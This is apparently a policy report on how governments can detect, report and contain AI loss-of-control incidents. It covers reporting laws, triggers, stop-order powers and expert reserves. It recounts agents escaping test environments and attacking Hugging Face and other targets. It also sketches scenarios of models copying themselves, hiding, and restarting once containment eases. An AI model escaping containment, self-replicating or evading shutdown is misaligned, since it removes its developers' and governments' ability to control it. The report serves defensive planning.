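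On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office later added that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair point about ordinary hacking, since reports of it would swamp a small office, but it is less convincing when a company's own models have left a test environment and attacked a third party. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it.

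In November, California's attorney general had to rely on the state's general unfair competition law to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had withheld details of those incidents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, commissioned an independent report and notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet tested these claims. Whichever side is right, a lawsuit four months after the event is a slow way for a government to learn what happened.

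### Two European duties with different dates

Article 73, often cited as the EU's rule on AI incidents, was not written for a case like this one. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), it covers high-risk systems, while Article 55 imposes a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 73 also requires companies that only use a high-risk system to pass on news of a serious incident. Freshfields says the draft guidance interprets this as a 24-hour deadline.

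The dates differ too. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. But the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 would have little to cover until those rules apply.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The Next Web reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, partly fills this gap with deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A provider that breaks the rules or supplies incomplete information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

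Commentators disagree about whether Article 55 applied to the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that future incidents may escape the reporting duty. Küsters thinks the breach probably fell outside the duty, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how it applies when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was never released, which supports the view that Article 55 did not apply. The law's purpose supports the view that it did, since a company should not gain an exemption because its containment failed.

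OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway, so nobody had to settle the question at once. It did not formally report another episode, in which its agents targeted a software registry called RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Accounts of the wiki case conflict. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it, while The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesman had confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived. By October the AI Office was examining incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

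Even a prompt report may contain little information. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

### Why a shorter deadline would not have been enough

If all these laws had covered the breach and OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own on 20 July, reports would have been due by 23 July under New York's 72-hour limit, 25 July under the European code's five-day limit and 4 August under California's 15-day limit. The intrusion had ended on 13 July, so no deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have produced a report while the attack was under way.

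A report on the earlier warning signs might have made a difference. If OpenAI had been required to report escapes from test environments even when they did no harm, officials could have asked in June what it was doing about them. This assumes that staff recognised the signs, which they did not always do. Still, it is the best argument for requiring companies to report near misses, which would be a better use of political effort than shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

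For decades, aviation investigators have examined near misses as well as crashes without assigning blame, so pilots have less reason to stay silent. The European Commission has taken a small step in this direction. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Designing severity levels and triggers

Somebody has to sort the reports that do arrive. Gomez and colleagues propose a sequence of eight criteria that ends in one of three decisions: "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help; or "discard". Simplified, the criteria ask:

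1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does the incident fall within the scheme's scope?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached severity level 4 or 5 out of 5?
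6. Would containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage with effects across borders?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The third criterion is based on a public health practice. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill. Gomez and colleagues think the same approach suits AI when there is little time to intervene, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and nobody can see both the cause and the consequences.

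When tested on ten incidents, the criteria classed five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. They worked well for sudden, serious events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. This is a weakness in the order of the questions, since investigators may establish AI's role last in a real attack. Ten cases judged by one team can't show how often the criteria would fail in practice.

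The later Hugging Face breach also tests the scheme. On 16 July, officials knew that an autonomous agent had broken into a company, but not whether its developer had lost control of it or a criminal was directing it. The scheme would probably have produced an alert at that point. Five days later, once OpenAI had identified its models, the third criterion would have called for escalation. Only the available information had changed between the two dates. Gomez and colleagues make the more general point that a trigger works only if people have agreed on what its terms mean and someone collects the data.

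Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss-of-control events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. It draws 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works and sorts them into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of the economic damage that US agencies treat as a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction, a narrower meaning than Bengio and colleagues use.

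By this measure the Hugging Face breach was a Deviation, while Gomez and colleagues' third criterion would escalate it immediately to the highest level. Both answers are reasonable, because Apollo's degrees measure the outcome and the criterion identifies a type of event that could become much worse. The degrees are useful for deciding how large a response to prepare, but less useful for raising an alarm, because nobody can be sure how hard an event is to stop until they have tried, and the first hour of a Bounded event may look just like a Deviation.

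Counting incidents together could reveal a danger that none of them shows alone. If California's figure of more than 80 losses of control is right, an official reading each report separately might dismiss all of them. EU rules require financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause, whereas under SB 53 each incident is assessed separately. For harms that build up gradually, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate. A regulator could apply this to escapes from test environments and open an inquiry when they rise suddenly, even if every escape was harmless. Several developers would first need to count escapes in the same way.

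### How many alarms would be false

Wider reporting brings in more warnings, and most of them will not be emergencies. Suppose, for illustration, that one report in 1,000 concerns a true emergency. Screening catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 reports:

- 100 are true emergencies, of which screening flags 95 and misses 5;
- 99,900 are not, of which screening flags 1,998.

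The chance that a flagged report is real is therefore 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998), or about 4.5%. The screening is accurate by most standards, but real emergencies are so rare that it produces about 21 false alarms for each one it detects.

That is acceptable if a flag only alerts a person to examine the report. An office that received 5,000 reports a year would have about 105 flagged, or two a week, which a small team of specialists could examine. If each flag automatically shut down a data centre, there would be about 100 mistaken shutdowns a year and five correct ones. Companies would go to court, hospitals would lose services, and the government would probably switch off the trigger before it was needed.

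An official can compare the two kinds of error directly. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the harm that acting would prevent and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, then acting is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If an alarm has a 4.5% chance of being real, responding is justified only if it would prevent at least 21 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm would cause. Saving the logs, calling the developer and alerting the testers easily meet that threshold. Pausing a single experiment for a few hours might too. Shutting down a large data centre meets it only if the possible harm is enormous, as it could be in a true loss of control. The formula doesn't rule out drastic action on weak evidence, but the result depends heavily on a guess about the size of the disaster.

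If a second, independent team examines the flagged reports with the same accuracy, about 90 true emergencies and 40 false alarms remain, and the chance that an alarm is real rises to 69%. However, the second team would miss five more emergencies and take some time. A second check also helps less if both teams make the same mistake, as they may if they read the same falsified log. The second team should therefore look at different evidence, such as the cloud provider's records or the victim's.

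Narrow triggers also help. If one in 20 reports in a category were a true emergency, about 71% of the alarms raised by the same screening would be correct, even without a second check. Confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights might be such a category, but "unusual model behaviour" plainly is not. Governments can therefore collect reports broadly but respond automatically to only a few kinds of event. The first automatic steps should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, and a named official should decide on anything more drastic, such as using shutdown powers.

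These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first. If only one report in 10,000 were a true emergency, the chance that a flagged report was real would fall to about 0.5%. No government yet has enough reports to estimate the true rate. An office that records what each report turned out to be, including those it dismissed, could begin to replace the invented rate with an estimate and adjust its triggers every year.

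## Writing the response plan and settling who can order a system stopped

An official who receives a credible warning on a Saturday night needs to know which plan applies, who is in charge and which orders are lawful. Most governments can answer those questions for a flood or an ordinary cyberattack, but few have answered them for an AI system that nobody controls.

### From the alarm to the first orders

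A response plan starts by specifying which reports activate it and how much of the plan each one activates. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk.

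*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of containment that a plan could use as activation levels. Class 0 measures disrupt at most one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict cloud regions, networks or robots. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher suggests that officials move up a class only when the incident's damage is of the same order as the damage the higher-class measure would cause.

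That rule guards against panic, but if a system is still copying itself, the damage so far is a poor guide to the damage it could do. Officials should weigh the harm still to come, as they would when setting a trigger.

The plan then has to name a lead agency. Many governments would default to their cyber agency. *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published in Open Forum by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, explains why this can go wrong. Australia defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these, so under a cyber plan the wrong people might attend the first meeting with the wrong instructions.

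Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against people, from accidental loss of control, in which many systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. Officials may not know which kind they are facing for the first few hours, so one agency should lead at the start, with the government's model testers advising it. It can hand over later if necessary, to a security agency in an adversarial case or a regulator in an accidental one. The plan should also name a deputy who can act when the minister is unreachable.

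### Developers, cloud providers and containment

The lead agency first calls the developer, which has the logs, and cloud providers, which can cut off computing power. Grundy and Sadler warn that these companies are mostly unfamiliar with emergency management and that their first contact with it should not come during a crisis. A plan needs a round-the-clock phone number for each company and a way for the company's staff to check that an order is genuine, since a criminal or an AI system could forge an order.

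Containment orders work differently in accidental and adversarial cases. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are preset automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly. American stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. If the circuit-breaker fails, the system should disconnect instead of continuing to run.

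For an adversarial system, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of escalating steps, each authorised at a higher level than the last. Responders would first isolate particular machines, then cut networks and computing power, and would shut down infrastructure only to prevent an existential disaster. They would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Gruetzemacher thinks an incident that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to involve only two or three, so officials may have to go straight from a local measure to a very broad one. Contingency planners can prepare an intermediate option by working out beforehand which customers a cloud provider could suspend without cutting off hospitals.

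### The public, allies and recovery

The public will notice a large containment measure immediately, because payments will fail or websites will disappear. Officials should prepare short messages that explain which services are down, what people should do and when the next announcement will come. They also need a channel that people trust, since AI can imitate a minister's voice. Openness is risky when the system can read the news. Gruetzemacher describes a hidden copy that restarts itself after finding reports that containment is easing. This risk could justify withholding the timing of some technical steps, but not concealing the emergency.

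Any country that hosts few frontier models should plan to contact its allies early in an incident. Britain and Australia could do little about a model running in Texas except ask American officials to act. According to Gruetzemacher, a government facing an incident spread over several countries must either get the other countries' cooperation or violate their sovereignty. Even the US would need partners if copies of a model were running abroad.

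Recovery should begin only once responders have neutralised the threat or judged what remains of it acceptable. Otherwise, switching the networks back on may undo the containment. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. But every extra day of checking prolongs the blackout, so the plan should list which services to restore first and what evidence is needed before restoring each one.

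The last stage is a review. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends the kind of no-blame investigation that aviation already uses. The review should also cover the government's orders, and someone outside the lead agency should be able to see who gave each one and on what evidence.

### Where the planners disagree

These planners agree that governments need arrangements for when efforts to prevent loss of control fail. They differ on how bad an event must be to count as loss of control. Somani and colleagues use a broad definition, whereas Gruetzemacher adopts the stricter one from Bengio and colleagues.

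They also favor different tools. Somani and colleagues think containment needs advances in technical AI safety, and that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Gruetzemacher relies more on physical dependencies. Even a very clever system needs chips, networks and electricity, which people can cut off if they have kept control of the switches.

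In October 2025, RAND followed its July study with an outline for response planning by Boudreaux and colleagues. Gruetzemacher describes the outline as a starting point that argues for urgency and focuses on the institutions and governance a response would require. Apollo Research gives more attention to preventing loss of control once society has become vulnerable to it. Its plan combines emergency response with testing, monitoring and rules on deployment, and aims to keep society in "perennial suspension", in which the danger persists but never leads to loss of control.

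The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used a broader definition in a September 2025 report. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the report examined how ready the UK was for AI security incidents, including disruption to critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors. A plan with this scope would be used more often, which would keep phone numbers current and staff in practice. It makes sense to activate a plan under the broad definition and reserve Gruetzemacher's higher classes for cases that meet the narrow one.

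Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the paper leaves out detection and verification, which is a serious gap. Yet the paper claims that a response should still function when both work poorly. That is plausible for an automatic cut-off but much less so for Class 2, which Gruetzemacher says requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real.

### What national plans contain

China is the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis, according to Open Forum. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". The operational detail is in separate guidance for companies that provide generative AI, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues explain that it sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.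 It also recommends automated monitoring of what goes into and comes out of a model, and sets out measures for each of four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparations underdeveloped. China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do not require developers to test for catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require such tests, with safety measures set in advance for each danger threshold.

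China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 gives some idea of how quickly the state can act. Companies and local governments had rushed to adopt it, and central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. But the state was mostly giving orders to bodies it owned or ran, and forcing a private developer to shut down its model would be a harder test.

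The American provisions are narrower. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, told NIST to work with industry so that the standards, methods and portable equipment of incident response teams cover AI. It also called for changes to the federal cybersecurity playbooks so that security officers consult AI specialists during an incident, and encouraged agencies to share information about AI vulnerabilities. These measures would help if an attacker tampered with a government AI system. The plan does not specify who would lead the response if a model escaped from a private company, or what that person could order.

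Australia's National AI Plan commits the country to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework, which assigns a minister, a coordinating department and a plan to each listed hazard. AI is not on the list. Grundy and Sadler want to add it, and to make clear that the law on critical infrastructure covers large AI computing providers. Their draft list of responses includes restricting access to a model, rolling back a service and isolating affected systems.

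| Country | What officials have decided | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI on the national emergency list, with incident types, severity levels and phases for providers | Mandatory tests and thresholds for catastrophic risks |
| United States | AI in the standards and playbooks of cyber response teams | A leader and powers for loss of control |
| Australia | AI incidents go through the general crisis framework | A listed AI hazard, a dedicated plan and industry contacts |
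| United Kingdom | Loss of control in the technology department's risk register, with general emergency machinery behind it | A dedicated plan and a specific power to stop a model |

China is ahead, but its lead is easy to overstate. A severity scale helps a company decide whom to call, but it does little against an escaped system unless officials can find the computers the system is using. The British and American governments have stronger testers, who could make a modest plan work better than you would expect from reading it.

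### Who can order a stop today

The EU has the clearest existing power over frontier models. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and may first seek commitments from the company. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But the power covers models on the European market, so it is hard to apply to a model that a company uses only internally, and it does not extend to a foreign data centre.

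The parliamentary committee found that British law gives no official a specific power to halt a model. Ministers could try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations that prohibit activities or requisition property. They can do this only if the emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid-19, so a plan that relies on them needs draft regulations that lawyers have already checked.

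In the US, the president has broad emergency powers, but Congress did not write them for stopping AI systems. The Communications Act lets a president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve foreign interests. It is doubtful whether either law would cover an American company's model in an American data centre. Courts can issue urgent injunctions, but somebody first has to find a legal claim that fits.

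California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, has no shutdown power in its frontier AI law either. The law, SB 53, directs the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025). China's Cybersecurity Law goes further, letting authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the State Council's approval. This power is broad and can be used quickly, but an independent court would be unlikely to stop its misuse.

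### The American proposals

California may be the first US state to create the power to order an AI model shut down. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations, in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

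Combining the two shutdown measures is sensible, because an order achieves little if the company has no tested way to carry it out. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The bill will have to define an emergency, name the official who gives the order and provide for an appeal.

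A proposed ballot initiative in California instead gave emergency powers to a commission. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a system's abilities. Such powers are harder for one politician to misuse when a commission holds them rather than a governor, but the commission's members would need a way to decide overnight.

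The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, the Obernolte–Trahan bill introduced in July. Besides outside audits, it would require risk-management frameworks and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties would help officials notice a problem, but they are not orders to stop a system. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the bill, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would instead bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

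Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a narrower power to block models. Politico published it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes when the government could use that power. It could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the threshold in California's law (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

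The department could not then give the order itself. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would have to persuade a federal court by making a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make an order harder to get than under existing law.

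| Power | Trigger | Speed | Review | Protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, in force | Breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | No fixed limit | EU courts, afterwards | Hearing rights for the provider |
| UK emergency regulations, in force | Threat of serious damage, with existing law inadequate | Potentially hours | Parliament, within seven days of receiving them | Automatic expiry |
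| California recommendations | An emergency, still to be defined | Immediate | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk above a casualty or damage threshold | As fast as a court rules | Federal judge, beforehand | No deference to officials |

Anthropic said the draft contained sensible policies that it had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised after the criticism to revise the wording that overrides state laws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its products hard to block. But a shutdown power is also dangerous, because a president could use it to punish a company, or to disable a rival's AI while keeping the government's own. Hashim, who is highly critical of the bill, accepts that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted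 Anthropic.

The main question is whether a judge should review a stop order before or after it takes effect. Prior review suits a planned release, where a week in court only delays the company, but it suits an escaped system badly, because evidence of imminent harm may not appear until the harm begins. A better rule for emergencies would let a named official, with a second official's agreement, order an immediate stop for perhaps 72 hours, after which the order would expire unless a judge extended it. Compensating companies harmed by mistaken orders would make the power fairer, and might make companies more willing to comply before contesting an order.

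### What a 35-second halt can and cannot do

OpenAI has built a much faster procedure for its own systems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI built the system after a difficult summer. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to test the containment continually.

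No government procedure comes close to 35 seconds. Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours allowed for an evaluator's report alone are more than 7,000 times as long. But the figure counts only the time after somebody gives the order. The full delay has three parts:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the order

OpenAI took more than a week to notice the July escape, so a 35-second halt would have been less than 0.006% of the time from escape to shutdown. Faster switches are worth having, but OpenAI would have gained far more by noticing a day earlier.

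The halt system also works only on computers that OpenAI controls. It could stop agents that depend on the company's servers for every step, as most agents do, but not a copy of the model running on someone else's machines. Stopping such a copy requires orders to cloud providers and probably help from other governments.

A company also might not always give the order. OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop its most important work for 11 days and survive, but they were voluntary, and a rival's imminent release might have changed the decision. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems, meaning that one company's pause does little if others continue.

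Governments could use the companies' ability to stop systems quickly without controlling the shutdown mechanisms themselves. A law could require every large developer to maintain a tested halt system and to obey a verified government order within minutes, even on weekends. Officials would still need good evidence to justify an order.

### Why a response could come too late

All of this may fail against a system that spreads quickly. Suppose an escaped model doubles its number of copies every 12 hours. After three days, one copy has become 64. If responders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the rest, their chance of finding all 64 is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. After six days there are 4,096 copies, and the chance of finding them all is practically zero.

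A capable system could avoid drawing attention until it had enough copies, or until people depended on it too heavily to switch it off. Somani and colleagues accept that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Gruetzemacher suggests that officials might deploy another AI to hunt the escaped one, but notes that the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, which could leave a government with two uncontrolled systems.

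Officials' hesitation adds to the delay. They know that shutting down networks or power will almost certainly cause damage, but they can only infer the danger from the AI system from a few logs. They will want to verify that danger first, and the most severe measures need the most verification. By the time they are confident enough to act, those measures may no longer work.

Copied weights create a separate problem, even if the model does nothing to resist a shutdown. Once the weights have been stolen or published, no order to the developer can recall them, and the copies may be in countries that refuse to help. Shutting down a chatbot also cannot take back weapon instructions it has already given to a terrorist.

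Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that governments need the ability to halt development before a dangerous system exists. They propose an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment internationally. They want countries to build it first and later use it to coordinate a halt. They think the other paths they consider, including today's light regulation and an American race to build advanced AI, carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

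This argument is persuasive if you expect the first serious escape to involve a system far more capable than its pursuers. A response plan could even do harm if it led governments to think they could safely allow such systems to be built.

### Which emergencies a response could still stop

Responders do not always have to find every copy at once. If copies double every 12 hours and responders remove more than half of them in each period, the number falls. One cloud provider may be running hundreds of copies, which could all be shut down together. Large models also need expensive chips, which are easier to trace than a file and limit how many copies can run. This advantage shrinks as models become cheaper to operate, and a few hidden copies could start the growth again.

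Gruetzemacher's main reply is that governments can improve the odds through resilience. Dangerous robots could be built to stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation through hardware that software cannot override. Power stations could keep physical shut-offs that people control. A country with food reserves and backup power could also survive a harsh containment measure, so its leaders would be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher calls these measures politically tractable, which is fair for backup power. But rebuilding the controls of every large power system would take years and a lot of money, and an AI with other ways to cause harm might not need the grid or robots.

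The two sides are often describing different emergencies:

| Emergency | What a response can probably do |
|---|---|
| A clumsy agent on a few known servers | Stop it, as Hugging Face did in July |
| A capable system that has just escaped and has few copies | Stop it only if officials can act within hours |
| Many modest copies across clouds and home computers | Reduce the number and the damage, without removing every copy |
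| AI agents in a fast, accidental chain reaction | Stop it with automatic cut-offs, but not with orders from ministers |
| Stolen or published weights | Protect likely targets, since recall is impossible |
| A highly capable system already embedded in infrastructure | Very little |
| Gradual dependence on AI over several years | Very little at short notice, because there is no single system to stop |

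Barnett and Scher are right about the embedded system, and probably about any system that can outplan the people hunting it. Supporters of response planning have the better argument on the first four rows, and all the publicly known escapes of 2026 are closest to the first row. Forecasts differ on how long escapes will stay closest to that row. Preparation is most valuable for the second row, because a few hours can determine whether the emergency becomes one of the hopeless cases.

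An Off Switch and a response plan would share many parts. Both require officials to know where the large computing clusters are, to have lawful authority over them and to have tested a shutdown order with the operators. They differ mainly in timing and international scope. A government unwilling to halt frontier development today could still build the shared parts. These would help it deal with a small escape next month and make a wider halt possible if it later changed its mind.

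## Bringing in outside experts and running exercises

In a serious AI emergency, a government would soon run out of people who can carry out its response plan. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time staff. Ten such desks, for jobs like reading logs, advising cloud providers and checking whether other models share the same fault, would need 42 people. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, but they specialise in different subjects, so only some could do any one of these jobs. Moving them to the emergency would also disrupt its normal testing.

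Governments can arrange in advance to borrow experts for such an emergency, and can run exercises to test those arrangements and the rest of the plan.

### A reserve of experts

The most detailed American proposal is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced with Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. In it, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues argue that permanent hiring cannot meet the need, because hundreds of specialists on salaries that compete with industry would cost too much and most people with up-to-date knowledge of frontier models work outside government.

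The kind of expert needed also depends on the crisis. In one of their seven scenarios, an AI agent that American intelligence agencies built for spying escapes during a test and spreads abroad. Experts would have to work out how to recognise its copies, help cloud providers cut them off and find out why it escaped. If hackers instead published a model with strong biological design abilities, experts would first have to judge what people could do with it.

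Borrowing these experts through the usual channels is slow:

| Step | Usual time | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Loan from a university or nonprofit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | 3–6 months, sometimes up to a year | Excludes companies and independent researchers |
| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Possibly quick, but internal reviews can delay it | Cannot do the work of regular staff |
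| Appointment under "Schedule A" rules, some of which cover critical hiring needs | Weeks or months | The government pays the whole salary |
| Order under an existing standby contract | Weeks, or one to two months at most | Setting up the contract takes several months or more |
| Secret clearance | Several months | US citizens only |
| Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence | 6 months to over a year | US citizens only |

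Suppose an agency had asked for an outside expert on 11 July 2026, when the Hugging Face intrusion began. If hiring took three months, the expert would have started work in mid-October. If the expert also needed a security clearance that took six months, they would have started in January 2027, even if the agency had run both processes at once.

O'Brien and colleagues want the government to do this slow work beforehand by setting up a national AI reserve corps. Officials would recruit and vet experts, get them security clearances and appoint them as "special government employees", a status for people who serve for a limited part of the year. Reservists would keep their normal jobs until an agency called them up. They would train together regularly and receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

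The report makes five other recommendations, including standby contracts, faster clearances and recruiters who understand AI. According to the report, only the reserve might be enough by itself. The cheapest recommendation is for each agency to list the AI experts it already employs and their clearances, which would also show what kinds of people the reserve should recruit.

A useful reserve would need many more members than a crisis requires, because only some of them would be available and suitable. Suppose it has 100 members and 60 can start within a day. If a third of those work for a company with a stake in the crisis, 40 remain. If a third of the 40 have the right speciality, about 13 people are available, enough to staff three desks around the clock. The clearance rules also limit recruitment, because many AI experts in the US are not citizens and others may fail the rules on past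 drug use. Some jobs, such as studying a model whose weights are public, need no secret information, so the reserve could also include people without clearances.

### The reserve the US has started to build

The US government has adopted part of this idea. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the federal personnel agency 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts. On 1 December the agency briefly published a draft recruitment page, in what it said was an error. According to the Washington Sun's account of the page, relayed by Wolfram (2026) in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances.

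The reserve is not yet designed for responding to an escaped model. The memorandum deals mainly with how military and intelligence agencies use AI, and the draft page sought people who could explain where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. If another department led the response to an escape from a private company, it would need a way to call on the reserve's experts. The government could arrange this now at little cost.

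Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told the Washington Sun that outside advisers are a "band aid" and cannot replace skilled staff inside agencies. More than a thousand employees have left the main federal cybersecurity agency. Reservists who join an agency with few skilled staff may find nobody able to brief them or judge their advice.

### When the experts work for the companies involved

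The people who know an escaped model best usually work for its developer. They may own shares in the company, and they will want to return to their jobs there in a few weeks, so they could play down the danger without meaning to. A rival's employee might exaggerate the danger, and could learn the developer's secrets.

O'Brien and colleagues explain that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules discourage these people from serving. Few would sell their shares for a few weeks of government work, and some restrictions continue after the work ends. Special government employees face lighter rules, which makes recruitment easier but does not remove the conflict of interest. The draft American page would bar volunteers from advising on matters tied to their own employers. That is a sensible default, but it would exclude the people who best understand an incident from advising on it.

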